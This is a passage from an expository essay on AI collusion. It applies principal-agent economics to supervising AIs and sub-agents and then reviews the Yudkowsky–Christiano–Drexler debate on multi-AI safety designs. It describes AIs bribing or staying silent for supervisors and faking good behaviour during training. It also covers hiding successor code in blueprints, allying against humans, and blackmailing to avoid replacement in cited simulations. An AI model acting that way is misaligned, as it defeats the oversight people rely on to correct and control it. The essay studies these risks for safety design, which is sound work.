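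The worker might also pay the foreman in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. In their model, the principal can ignore such advance payments if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information. When supervision is expensive, paying the foreman for reports may not be enough, because searching must also be worth her while.

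### Collusion-proof contracts

Suppose the company pays nothing for reports, and the worker gives the foreman 6 of his 10. He keeps 4, and because k is 0.5, the 6 is worth 3 to her. The company could instead promise her 3 for proof and let the exposed worker keep 4. Both would be as well off as before, neither could gain from a side agreement, and the company would pay out 7 instead of 10.

This is an example of the *collusion-proofness principle*: whatever a principal can achieve with a contract that permits collusion, it can also achieve with a collusion-proof one. An economist looking for the best contract therefore needs to consider only collusion-proof ones. The principle requires that the principal know what side agreement the parties would make and can pay them at least as efficiently as they pay each other. It can fail if the principal doesn't know what kind of supervisor it has.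 If only one foreman in ten would take a bribe and the rest report honestly without extra pay, tolerating bribery costs the company an average of 1 per case, while paying every foreman for her report costs 5.

### Private information among the colluders

The worker in Tirole's model knows what the foreman has found. Collusion is harder when the parties keep secrets from each other, because each has to be persuaded to reveal what it knows before they can agree on a joint lie. Laffont and Martimort (1997) analysed contracts for such agents in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*.

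Their next paper, *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998), which appeared in a journal in 2000, concerns a government that wants to provide a public good to two agents. Each agent privately places either a high or a low value on the good. A third party offers them a side contract that tells them what to report to the government and what to pay each other. The cost of preventing collusion depends on how closely the two values are related:

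- If they are unrelated, prevention costs the government nothing, provided that it can offer the two agents different terms.
- If they are positively correlated, prevention has a cost. Without collusion, even a slight correlation would let the government recover the agents' whole surplus, because it could make each agent's tax depend on the other's report. Agents who coordinate their reports can defeat this scheme, and the government has to change how much of the good it provides.
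- If they are almost perfectly correlated, the agents seldom have different values, so the government can refuse to produce anything when their reports differ. This breaks up the coalition at almost no cost.

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) describes a more general method, called selling the firm to the agents. In its example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier knows only its own cost, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In an ordinary auction where the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, the designated loser bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

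Che and Kim change the payments so that the buyer always pays 2/3 to the *losing* bidder, who then pays the winner its bid to do the job. A supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. For example, suppliers with costs of 0.3 and 0.6 bid 0.6 and 0.7. The first does the job and makes a profit of 0.3, while the second keeps about 0.07. Whatever the two arrange between themselves, the buyer pays 2/3, so their joint profit is 2/3 minus the cost of doing the job. That profit is highest if the supplier with the lower cost does it, which is also what happens without collusion.

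The method also works when the principal's best plan sacrifices some efficiency to keep information rents low. Suppose, with invented figures, that this plan creates a surplus of 40, of which the agents keep 15 as rents and the principal gets 25. The agents would prefer a plan that creates 44, but persuading them all to reveal what they know would take 22 in rents. The principal collects a fixed 25, which leaves only 19 for rents, so the colluders can't finance the larger plan. They couldn't finance any other plan either, because the principal would already have chosen a plan that left more than 25 after rents.

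Selling the firm works when the agents' private information is unrelated. When the information is correlated, it works under reasonable conditions with at least three agents but fails with two, which is consistent with Laffont and Martimort's result. If only some of the agents collude and their private information is unrelated, the principal can often protect itself by identifying just two members of the coalition.

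The agents must also be indifferent to risk, have enough funds to cover losses, and sign up before they can collude. In the procurement example, both suppliers have costs above 2/3 one time in nine. They then lose money jointly, and would refuse to take part if they could confer beforehand. *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009) allows bidders to collude over whether to participate. The best auction can still be made collusion-proof in some cases, for example if at least one bidder is not in a cartel.

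### Second auditors and leniency

In 1993 Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée extended Tirole's model to a company with two auditors. The internal auditor may collude with the manager. An external auditor won't, but costs more, so the company uses one only some of the time.

To see how this helps, return to the foreman. When she claims to have found nothing, the company sends an external auditor with probability q. This auditor always finds proof if there is any, and the company then fines the foreman P. The worker now expects to keep his rent only with probability 1 − q, so he offers less for her silence, and she also risks the fine. The reward needed for an honest report falls to

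k(1 − q)R − qP.

With R = 10, k = 1, q = 0.2 and P = 10, this is 8 − 2 = 6, compared with 10 before. With a fine of 40, the company needs no reward. But it may also fine a foreman who honestly missed the evidence, and it would have to pay her more to accept that risk. The arrangement also gives her no extra reason to report evidence that the second auditor would miss.

If the second auditor is corruptible too, competition between them can still help. Suppose both hold the same proof and the company rewards only the first to report it. The worker then has to compensate each auditor for the reward she could collect by reporting alone. With k = 1 and a reward slightly above 5, silencing both would cost more than the 10 he can offer. The company then pays a little over 5 once, instead of 10.

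Competition authorities use a similar incentive when they offer leniency, which reduces or waives the penalty for the first cartel member to confess. In the first section, components A and B could sustain their bargain to wave each other's code through if the discount factor δ was at least 1/3. If the scores stay the same but the company has a 20% chance in each round of the bargain of detecting it and fining each component 5, each component loses an average of 1 per round. If the bargain survives detection and a component that breaks it still risks the fine in that round, δ must be at least 1/2. If that component can escape the fine by reporting the bargain, the requirement rises to 2/3.

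Leniency therefore works by making betrayal more rewarding, and it has little effect on parties who do not want to betray each other. A and B can also abuse it if the company's reward for reporting first is larger than the other party's fine. They can stage an agreement, expose it and share the difference.

### The higher-level AI as supervisor or as principal

Tirole's model applies to an AI system if the company is the principal, the higher-level AI is the supervisor and a component is the agent. Suppose the company allots a component 18 hours of computing time for a job that needs only 8. The component can use the other 10 for its own objective, such as polishing output that a separate grader will score. The higher-level AI can see from the logs that the job took 8 hours, and if it reports this, the company will cut the allowance. So R is 10 hours, and k is what each hour the component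 hands over is worth to the higher-level AI.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, instead treat the supervising AI as the principal and its sub-agents as the agents. They argue that sub-agents have private information because a supervisor can't fit everything they have read into its own context window, can't interpret their internal computations, and may not see their reasoning. If the sub-agents also have conflicting goals, the supervisor faces the two standard problems of economic theory: *moral hazard*, where an agent acts unseen against the principal's interest, and *adverse selection*, where an agent misrepresents what kind of agent it is before it gets the job.

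Rauba and colleagues propose treating scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, as a case of these two problems and borrowing remedies from economics. Their example is a gold-mine owner who can't see how hard a worker digs. With a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. Adding a $100 bonus for a good result leads the worker to make an effort and raises the expected profit to about $1,433.

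Treating the supervising AI as the principal is reasonable if that AI wants what the company wants, but it leaves out collusion between the AI and the component it supervises. If the supervising AI lets the component withhold 10 spare hours from the company in return for 6 of them, the deal counts as a successful contract between principal and agent in the two-level model. The company's loss of 10 hours doesn't appear because the company isn't in the model. Adding a separate principal-agent relationship between the company and the supervising AI wouldn't be enough unless the analysis also allowed for deals between the two AIs.

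Some of the remedies that Rauba and colleagues list could encourage collusion. For example, a tournament rewards the best performer in a group, which gives each sub-agent a reason to work hard. But the sub-agents can all save effort by agreeing to do less.

Economists have also studied whether a principal should contract with every agent directly or let one agent contract with the others, as a company does when it lets a coordinator instruct the other components. Che and Kim's results suggest that the risk of side deals between agents is not a reason to delegate, at least when the agents' private information is unrelated. Delegation does as well as direct contracts only if the company can observe what each agent contributes and the coordinating agent has to accept the job before it consults the others. In many AI systems the company sees only the combined result, so the first condition would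 not hold.

*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) is more favourable to delegation. It argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with the workers below them, if the two sides have private information and their collusion reduces the organisation's surplus. This argument would support giving a higher-level AI more freedom only if both conditions hold.

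### What could serve as payment

Components with access to bank accounts or cloud credits could pay each other. Others could give each other computing time, useful data or favourable evaluations. A higher-level AI could reward a component with easy assignments.

Unlike money, these payments can be worth more to the higher-level AI than the component gives up, which raises k. The component may lose nothing by giving a favourable evaluation that is worth a lot to the higher-level AI. Or suppose the company scores the higher-level AI on delivery dates. The component could then help its supervisor more by skipping tests it has no interest in running than by offering any bribe in hours. If each unit the component gives up is worth 2 to the higher-level AI, then k = 2, and the company would have to pay 20 for a report that saves it 10. It would do better to read the logs itself or take the delivery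 date out of the score.

Sometimes the higher-level AI will stay silent without receiving a transfer. If training has given it some of the same preferences as the component, it may value each unit of the component's gain at, for example, 0.3. Silence is then worth 3 to it, so the company must offer a reward of at least 3 for a report. In general, if it values each unit at v, the minimum reward is R times the larger of k and v. Preventing transfers does not reduce v, so the company must still offer at least R times v.

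Auction theory also suggests that blocking side payments isn't enough to prevent collusion. In *Weak cartels and collusion-proof auctions*, Che, Condorelli and Kim (2018) studied bidders who coordinate without such payments. They found that neither efficient nor revenue-maximising auctions are collusion-proof, except under special conditions on the bidders.

### Whether penalties matter to a component

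A fine can deter a component only if the component foresees it and acts partly to avoid it. A language model may have no use for money, and a sub-agent that exists for one task has nothing to lose afterwards. In economic terms, the sub-agent has no wealth from which to pay a fine, which rules out contracts that depend on large penalties. A later section describes experiments that test whether language models respond to deposits and penalties.

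A penalty during training changes the model directly, so it can work even if the model doesn't foresee it. But the company can penalize only the collusion it detects.

Threatening to replace a component could be a stronger penalty if the component acts as though it wants to continue, but the threat also increases R because the component has more to gain from a suppressed report. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. A simulated threat may not have the same effect as a real one, but these results are a reason not to assume that harsher penalties produce better behaviour.

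A more general objection is that language models don't maximise anything consistently, so neither rewards nor penalties will work as the theory predicts. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption of consistent maximising suits AI better than humans, because developers explicitly train models to optimise objective functions. This reply goes too far, because a model trained to score well on one objective need not pursue a reward that someone later describes in its prompt. Liang and Xu's negotiators departed from the theory even when given their payoff formulas.

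### Whether copies have secrets from each other

Two copies of one model can predict a good deal about each other's behaviour, but they can still have private information if they have read different files or used different tools. For example, a copy that has spent an hour testing a module has information about it that a copy working elsewhere lacks.

The theory treats information about the job and information about the agent's character in the same way, but across copies the two can be correlated to different degrees. The copies' dispositions are almost perfectly correlated, while their knowledge of the job may be nearly unrelated if they work on different modules, or strongly related if they work on the same one. When they work on the same module, Laffont and Martimort's result for near-perfect correlation would suggest a simple defence, which is to ask both copies and stop the job if their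 reports differ.

But that result assumes that the colluding agents can't prove to each other what they know. Software agents may easily be able to do this, for example by sharing their full logs. Laffont and Martimort note that under strong correlation, the constraints on the principal are quite different if the agents can credibly disclose their information. Two copies that have compared logs can submit the same false report. Shared logs would also help components in Che and Kim's procurement auction recognise the one case in nine in which both should refuse the job.

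A company could try to preserve private information by blocking agents' access to each other's logs, but this also makes legitimate work harder, since components often need to know what the others have done. The company could also use different models, which would be less able to predict each other's dispositions, though they may still learn the same facts.

### Who enforces the side agreement

Laffont and Martimort assume that a third party enforces the agents' side contract, even though no court will enforce a bribe. They describe this assumption as a shortcut for modeling the repeated dealings through which collusion actually arises. The assumption gives an upper bound on what colluders can achieve.

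Repetition alone is weaker. Suppose that in every round the higher-level AI first keeps quiet, and the component then hands over t of its 10 hours. If the component keeps everything once, the higher-level AI reports it in every later round and it never gets a spare hour again. Paying is worthwhile for the component only if

(10 − t)/(1 − δ) is at least 10,

which means that t can be at most 10δ. A component with δ = 0.6 can credibly promise 6 hours but not 7. With k = 1, the company therefore needs to offer only 6 for an honest report, not 10. In general the minimum reward falls from kR to δkR, and a component that takes no account of later rounds can't credibly promise anything.

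The company can make collusive agreements harder to enforce by assigning a new component to each job, so that none expects to meet the same supervisor again, or by deleting the records that would show who kept a promise. The supervisor may be able to undo both measures. It often chooses which component gets the next job and keeps its own memory of past work, so it can give more jobs to a component that kept its promise and stop using one that broke it.

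## The argument over whether design can rule collusion out

Tirole's model and its successors assume that a principal can set rules its agents can't get around. AI safety researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether this would hold for AIs more capable than the people supervising them.

### Yudkowsky's objection to using several AIs

In 2004 a member of a mailing list suggested having four friendly AIs watch over one another. If one of them changed its goals and the change later proved disastrous, the other three could outvote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. In his reply, *Re: One or more AIs??* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he quoted his 2003 letter to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology.

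One of the letter's two arguments is that people trust groups more than individuals because humans can't merge. Suppose a messenger's heart and knees each fail on 10% of journeys. One messenger gets through 81% of the time, and at least one of two gets through about 96% of the time. If the two could merge into one messenger with a spare heart and spare knees, that figure would rise to 98%. AIs may be able to merge like this, so Yudkowsky expects a single AI with redundant parts to be at least as reliable as a group. This argument concerns accidental failures and doesn't apply to components that work against each other on purpose.

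Yudkowsky imagines one AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples. If they are about equally strong, both do better by dividing the solar system than by fighting over it, and they do better still if they also divide whatever humans are using. People in their position might feel they owed the humans something, because evolution gave people a sense of fairness, but these AIs would have no such sense. To the humans, the result would look much like a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples. Yudkowsky adds that if humans had a threat strong enough to make both AIs treat them fairly, the same threat would work on a single AI.

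He later turned this into a rule that anyone who doesn't know how to achieve something safely with one AI shouldn't expect to manage it with two. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose proposals combined parts with different objectives, answered him in *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015). Christiano points out that engineers already build such systems. A self-driving car has separate components for vision, route planning and control, and nobody has written down a precise definition of good driving for them all to pursue. In a generative adversarial network, one part produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The images come to resemble the real ones, although the two parts share no objective. Designers work this way because they often can't turn what they want into a measure they can use for training.

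Christiano nevertheless regards collusion as the best-founded reason to doubt such designs, and he makes the case for it in detail before answering it.

### Stealing cookies

Two agents each get one chance a day to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, it gets 1 and the thief loses 2. Each agent therefore has an incentive to guard the cookies from the other, and the owner doesn't have to pay them to do it.

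If the agents meet only once, no cookies are stolen. Once a theft is under way, the other agent gets 1 for interfering and 0 for doing nothing, so it interferes. A would-be thief can predict this, so it chooses not to steal and gets 0 instead of losing 2.

Now suppose they meet every day, and both steal and ignore each other's thefts until one of them interferes. After that, both stop every theft, so neither tries again. An agent that keeps to this arrangement gets 1 a day, which with discount factor δ is worth

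1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

An agent that stops tolerating the other's theft gets 2 that day (1 from its own theft and 1 from stopping the other's) and nothing afterwards. Tolerance is worth 1/(1 − δ), so it is stable if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, tolerance is worth 10 and betrayal 2.

The owner could respond by making sure the agents meet only once. Christiano lists several ways in which they might still manage to steal:

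- **They make commitments.** Each agent binds itself to stop the other's theft if and only if the other stops its own. Both then steal and nobody interferes.
- **They read each other's reasoning.** An agent that can't make a binding promise may be able to alter its own policy, or give itself a false belief, such as that interfering never works. If the other agent can see the alteration, it serves as a promise. Conversation could have the same effect if lying takes any extra mental work, and agents that can observe each other at all can use what they observe as messages.
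- **They predict each other.** Whether this works depends on what the designer optimised. An agent chosen because its whole policy pays well may tolerate thefts by agents that would tolerate its own. An agent chosen because each separate decision pays well will interfere.
- **They simulate each other.** Christiano mentions this route for agents that favour simple explanations of what they observe, but he doesn't explain it. Presumably an agent might suspect that it is inside the other's simulation and behave as the other would like.

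Christiano doesn't know whether the list is complete, and he admits that some of the later routes are strange. But each time the owner closes one route, the agents still have the same reason to look for another. He compares this to relying on a thief being unable to jump quite high enough to reach the cookies. A cautious designer would assume that if one part of a system is optimised for X and another for Y, the system will pursue some combination of X and Y. The design fails if the designer wanted something else, such as for the cookies to be left alone.

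### Learners that don't bargain

Christiano then argues that this conclusion doesn't apply to *act-based agents*, which are trained to maximise the immediate evaluation of each action. Such an agent may still contribute to long-term plans, but only because the people who evaluate its actions consider the long term.

His argument depends on how stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, updates a model. In round i, the model fᵢ receives an input Bᵢ, which may include what a partner has just done. Its output is scored by a loss ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ), which is lower for better outputs. The procedure then makes a small change to the model that would have reduced the loss on that same input. The partner may have been reacting to the model's earlier behaviour, but the procedure treats Bᵢ as fixed and doesn't account for how a different model would have changed what the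 partner did.

For convex problems, in which a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, this procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any fixed alternative model f′ and any number of rounds T,

Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R(T),

where both sums run over all T rounds and R(T) grows more slowly than T. In other words, the learner's average loss ends up at most slightly above that of the best fixed alternative. (Christiano's wording has the inequality backwards, but the argument he builds on it requires this direction.) The difference between the two sums is also called regret, but unlike in the audits by Nakamura and colleagues, the comparison is with what one learner could have done about the inputs it actually received.

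Suppose a learner has let its partner steal on 1,000 days because the partner does the same in return. Given the partner's actual thefts, a model f′ that always interfered would have earned 1 more on each of those days. The learner's regret is already 1,000 and grows by 1 every day, which the guarantee rules out in the long run. In reality the partner would have retaliated and both would have ended up with less, but the comparison doesn't account for this because it gives f′ the same inputs as the learner. Training therefore pushes the learner towards interfering, even if it will be worse off. The learner doesn't sacrifice performance on its task to influence its partner, as reciprocal tolerance would require it to.

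Even in convex problems, the guarantee lets the learner ignore some thefts. If R(T) is 10√T, the learner may have a regret of up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, so it could ignore a tenth of the thefts. Over a million rounds, it could ignore 1% of them. This would be acceptable for cookies, but a bound on average regret offers little protection if one ignored theft could cause a disaster.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a round. If training gives a single score to a long project, a component can earn a better score by going easy on its partner early, so that the partner goes easy on it later in the same project. Hong and colleagues score whole attempts at a query this way. An agent trained like this is act-based from one attempt to the next, but not within an attempt, so the guarantee doesn't exclude bargains in which the favor is returned before the attempt ends.

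Christiano also suggests checking other training methods, such as temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run value of a situation from the estimated value of the next one. He sees no obvious problem with that method. He also expects engineers to treat collusion as a bug. If a car's vision system began distorting its reports to improve the control system's score, the car would be dangerous, and the manufacturer would have strong reason to find out why.

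### Agents that training produces by accident

Christiano recognises two ways his argument could be undermined by the fact that training a neural network is not a convex problem. If gradient descent ran for long enough on a flexible enough model, parts of the model might survive by distorting the training process in their own favour, somewhat like selfish genes. Or the easiest way for a network to do well at many tasks might be to become a sophisticated agent with its own goals and a willingness to collude. In 2015 he saw little reason to expect this. If it did happen, he thought designers would probably be unable to control such an agent's values at all, and they might end up with, for example, an AI that loves hamburgers and does its job in exchange for them.

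In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that training a system hard on a particular loss doesn't make it pursue that loss in new situations. His example is that evolution optimised humans only for reproductive success, yet humans invented contraception. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano disputes much of the list but accepts a version of this point. He writes that rewarding a model doesn't generally make it want reward, and that a very capable AI could have almost any motivation and still do well in training, because doing well helps it preserve its influence.

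Such an agent could satisfy the regret guarantee perfectly. Suppose it wants cookies in the long run. It stops every theft during training to avoid being changed by the next update, so its regret is zero. Once training ends and the developer fixes its parameters, the agent and its partner begin to steal. The guarantee covers only the rounds in which training was still correcting the model. An auditor could not distinguish this agent from an act-based one by looking at the training record.

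Christiano and Yudkowsky largely agree about agents that do have long-term goals. Christiano says that a designer who combines several such agents should expect the result to serve some mixture of their goals. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* presents "limited" AI, including AI that cares only about the short run, and checks and balances among AIs as two separate hopes for safety, but in Christiano's argument, the checks and balances depend on the AIs being limited.

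He suggests several ways to strengthen the limits. If each agent cares only about its next payoff, a plan with many steps needs the cooperation of many short-lived decision-makers, none of which gains from the plan's success. Designers can also avoid giving an agent's internal parts their own goals, and choose a decision method that ignores what similar agents will decide. They can train agents on situations in which collusion would be tempting. Humans may struggle to invent situations that would fool a sophisticated learner, but other AIs could help.

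### Drexler's conditions

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), Drexler argues that developers can provide very advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, without building a single agent that pursues broad goals. In Section 20, he considers *oracles*, systems that answer questions. He allows that each oracle may be untrustworthy and have a reason to help deceive its users, and asks what would make joint deception difficult. He pairs each condition that makes collusion easier with one that disrupts it, and argues that ordinary engineering already favours the disruptive conditions.

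| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Ordinary design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| A plan that survives some defections | A plan that one defector can ruin | Have several critics check each answer |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Give proposers and critics different objectives |
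| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe | Use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier problems |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation | Give each system only the information its task requires |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels | Connect only those systems that need to be connected |

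Drexler added the row on communication when he republished the argument in 2022. It also appears in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later version with comments from 2025.

In the cookie game, agents without memory can't punish each other, so the game is effectively a single round and thefts stop. Large numbers help only if the agents are also diverse. Suppose ten critics check an answer, and each would stay silent about a deception with probability 0.7. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they are copies that always choose alike, it is still 70%. Large numbers also help only if one honest critic is enough to block the answer. If an answer needs just six approvals out of ten, six deceivers can pass it.

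One critic of the argument pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough allies for a coup. This example fits Drexler's conditions better than it may appear to, because a coup needs only some of the members. Adding members can therefore make a coup easier, even though it makes a secret harder to keep when any member can reveal it.

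The critic's point matters for systems that act. Ten AI critics can protect the user of an oracle because a bad answer is harmless until the user relies on it. If the same ten systems can move money or change software, a few of them may be able to do damage before the others object. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes a design meant to separate advice from action. AIs propose and criticise plans, humans choose between the plans with AI advice, specialised agents carry out the steps, and other AIs monitor progress and report to humans.

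Critics also doubted that developers could maintain the conditions in practice. Copies of a model might collude with each other, communication is hard to restrict among systems on the internet, and language models trained on much the same text have similar knowledge. Drexler replied that designers should often count copies as a single source of information and use different systems for different roles. He also proposed denying the systems a shared clock, so that they can't coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerunning a copy from a saved state many times to see whether it behaves differently when the circumstances change. An agent that lies only when it expects to go undetected would then have to distinguish the real occasion from many test runs.

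He also considers superintelligent oracles that infer from very little information that others like them exist, and cooperate with them on that basis alone. He answers that oracles this capable would also infer that some of the others are different from them and have the job of exposing deception, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. This may be true if those other oracles really do gain from exposing deception, but it assumes that the designer succeeded in giving them that objective. Yudkowsky doubts that current training can do this.

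Current practice gives mixed support to the claim that ordinary engineering favours Drexler's conditions. Developers do use separate critics and narrow assignments. But agents in Anthropic's coding product can message each other directly, workers in *ArcticSwarm* keep their records when they change roles, and many systems run all their agents on one model. These choices make the systems more useful, which suggests that developers would have to give up some usefulness to maintain the conditions. They don't show that the conditions would fail to prevent collusion.

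### The gains from cooperation

Yudkowsky objects that all such designs try to make AIs choose an outcome that is worse for all of them. If twenty AIs much more intelligent than their designers would all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is arrogant to expect an arrangement of rewards to stop them, even if the designers can't say how the AIs would cooperate.

*AGI Ruin* gives an example with only two AIs. One designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, and the other checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its work. This is enough to secure approval if the checker can verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. Yudkowsky also offers a version that requires no unusual decision theory. The designer hides in its blueprint the code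 of a new AI that will divide the universe equally between them. The checker understands the code and approves the blueprint, and the humans build it without understanding the code.

Humans can't join such a deal because they can't verify what the AIs will do, and the AIs can't rely on the humans either. Yudkowsky argues that if humans could predict an AI well enough to join, they wouldn't need several AIs, because they could bargain with one or build one they knew would cooperate. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the worry that AIs might cooperate voluntarily and keep each other in check, as the branches of a government do, while together governing humans without any check.

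Yudkowsky concedes that fairly weak AIs produced by gradient descent might fail to cooperate, but asks how anyone could use them to stop others from building stronger ones soon afterwards. Drexler replies that systems with limited tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build strong defences before anyone has dangerous AI. Yudkowsky would prefer a single AI that thinks about one technology and never about minds. He considers a system of AIs that look for deception in each other more dangerous, because it has to be good at thinking about deception.

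### Whether rival AIs have anything to gain

Agents can generally gain from cooperating, but two players in a *constant-sum* game cannot. Their payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens, so any agreement that benefits one harms the other. Some participants in the debate thought that AIs with ambitious long-term goals would be in this position, since each would want the whole universe for its own purposes.

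Others replied that this overlooks the possibility of both AIs losing. Suppose each AI gets 1 if it ends up with everything and 0 otherwise. If humans shut both down, each gets 0. If the AIs overpower the humans together and then toss a coin for everything, each expects 0.5, so both prefer this to a shutdown. The game is not constant-sum, because the payoffs total 1 if either AI wins and 0 if neither does. For the toss to be no better than a shutdown, each AI would have to dislike the other's victory as much as it valued its own. With payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 if the other wins and 0 for a shutdown, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

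The defender of the constant-sum view considered it very unlikely that every AI would lose. In his model, one agent eventually becomes strong enough to remove all the others, so any alliance is temporary, and humans are as likely as an AI to be in the winning one. This is reasonable about the very long run, but humans wouldn't benefit much if two AIs overpowered them together and quarreled later. Rivals also have further reasons to make a deal, because fighting uses up resources, and an AI that values its second galaxy less than its first would rather have half the universe for certain than gamble on all of it.

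A designer might try to create opposed objectives deliberately. Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with exactly opposite goals could have a reason to betray each other, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to train goals so precisely. Christiano suggests a game in which one learner's score is always the negative of the other's, though he notes that even then their interests are not perfectly opposed. Suppose the winner of a debate scores 1 and the loser −1. Within the rules, the debaters have nothing to gain from cooperating, but both would gain if they could work together to tamper with the scoring so that it records 1 for each of them. Christiano still expects nearly opposed goals to make collusion much harder, because the learners have few ways to benefit at the same time.

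### Alliances between misaligned AIs

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs can ally against people as long as they can communicate with each other better than with humans, even if they don't read each other's code or reason alike.

The essay asks the reader to imagine a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations. The nations hate each other, so the tribesman offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. But the two nations have diplomats, a shared history and frequent meetings, and they can convey in two seconds what takes the tribesman ten minutes of halting explanation. The nation he approached hints to its rival about his offer in order to win a concession elsewhere. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable. Eventually the rival makes a better offer than the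 tribesman could, and the two nations divide the land between them. They reach this deal because they had many more chances to improve it than he had to improve his, and they never had to trust or like each other.

In the essay's more speculative version, the AIs agree to build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own and hand everything over to it. Humans can't take part because they don't know how to specify their values for such a machine. Critch showed that fixed weights are generally not Pareto-optimal if the AIs have different beliefs.

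One reader disputed the history, arguing that colonial powers often fought each other, indigenous peoples took sides, and their choice of ally made a difference. The reader thought the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The same reader expected some AIs to be partly aligned with humans. Those AIs would have the most in common and be natural allies, while the rest would cooperate only out of necessity. So the essay's conclusion depends on none of the AIs caring about people. If a few do, better communication among AIs might help the side that includes humans.

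Another reader thought the essay was wrong about how software works. A typical web service reads a request, returns an answer and keeps neither. An AI used in this way might assess an intensive-care patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without knowing who asked or whether anyone was watching, so it would have no occasion to negotiate. This is close to Drexler's design, and the reply is convincing for AIs that run this way, but agents that work on a shared project for days, with notes and a message board, are much more like the diplomats.

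### Large ensembles and two-player designs

Drexler has convinced David Dalrymple, another AI safety researcher, that collusion can be made very unlikely, but Dalrymple thinks this takes careful design and a large number of systems. For two AIs playing a game without further constraints, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the AIs become more capable.

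His example of a two-player design is *AI safety via debate*, a proposal in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Their scores are opposed, but the design doesn't meet several of Drexler's other conditions. There are only two players, they may be copies of one model, and each can observe everything the other says. If both decide to steer the judge away from a topic, there is no third system to raise it. Two players also need only one agreement between them, whereas ten players who must all stay silent form 45 pairs, any of which could disagree.

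Dalrymple also favours algorithms in which the AI affects how fast the answer arrives but not whether it is correct. One is branch and bound, a method of finding the best solution to a problem such as planning a delivery route. Suppose the best route so far is 100 km long. If the program can prove that every route starting with a certain street is at least 105 km, it can discard them all without examining each one. An AI can help by suggesting where to search or how to prove a tighter limit, and the program checks each proof before relying on it. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the program accept a worse route as the best. Dalrymple thinks AIs in this role would have very little ability to coordinate with each other or seek power. The approach works only for problems that someone can state exactly, which excludes much of what companies want AI to do, including most software reviews.

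### Premises in dispute

Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of AI in mind. Christiano defends systems that aim for a good evaluation of their next action, Drexler defends systems that answer one question and keep no memory of it, and Yudkowsky describes agents with lasting goals. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question. Researchers can test whether a model trained only on single actions will accept a worse score now to influence a partner later. If it does not, the result would be only moderately reassuring, because an agent with lasting goals might recognise the test and behave as if it had none.

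Whether limited systems can compete is also an empirical question. If AIs without memory or free communication perform nearly as well as those with both, companies may adopt Drexler's conditions for ordinary business reasons. Companies might not adopt them if these AIs perform much worse, even if the conditions would be perfectly effective at preventing collusion.

The two sides also make different assumptions about how well AIs can predict and verify each other's behaviour. Yudkowsky's designer and checker need to understand each other's commitments much better than humans can. Experiments can measure how often two existing models coordinate without communicating, and whether this becomes less common when the models come from different developers. But Yudkowsky's claim is about sufficiently intelligent AIs, so failures to collude among weaker models are only weak evidence against it. Successful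 collusion among weaker models would be evidence against Drexler's position only if it happened under the conditions he specifies.

The dispute is partly about who has the burden of proof, which no experiment can settle. Drexler claims that some arrangement of systems prevents collusion, and he says that the failure of a similar arrangement doesn't refute this. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof that collusion is inevitable. He accepts that AIs that would betray each other could exist in principle, but doubts that current methods can find them in time. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that Yudkowsky readily assumes that future AIs will find some way to cause trouble, but is much less willing to assume that future researchers will find some way to stop them. The objection is partly fair, but the researchers have the harder task because their design has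 to keep working for as long as people use it, while the AIs in it need to find only one way around it.

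## Experiments on AI agents that share a task

Experiments can test some of what Yudkowsky, Christiano and Drexler dispute, such as whether agents collude without being trained or told to. Several research groups have given language-model agents a shared task or game, let them communicate, and compared their behavior with what the task required.

### Tasks with explicit control domains
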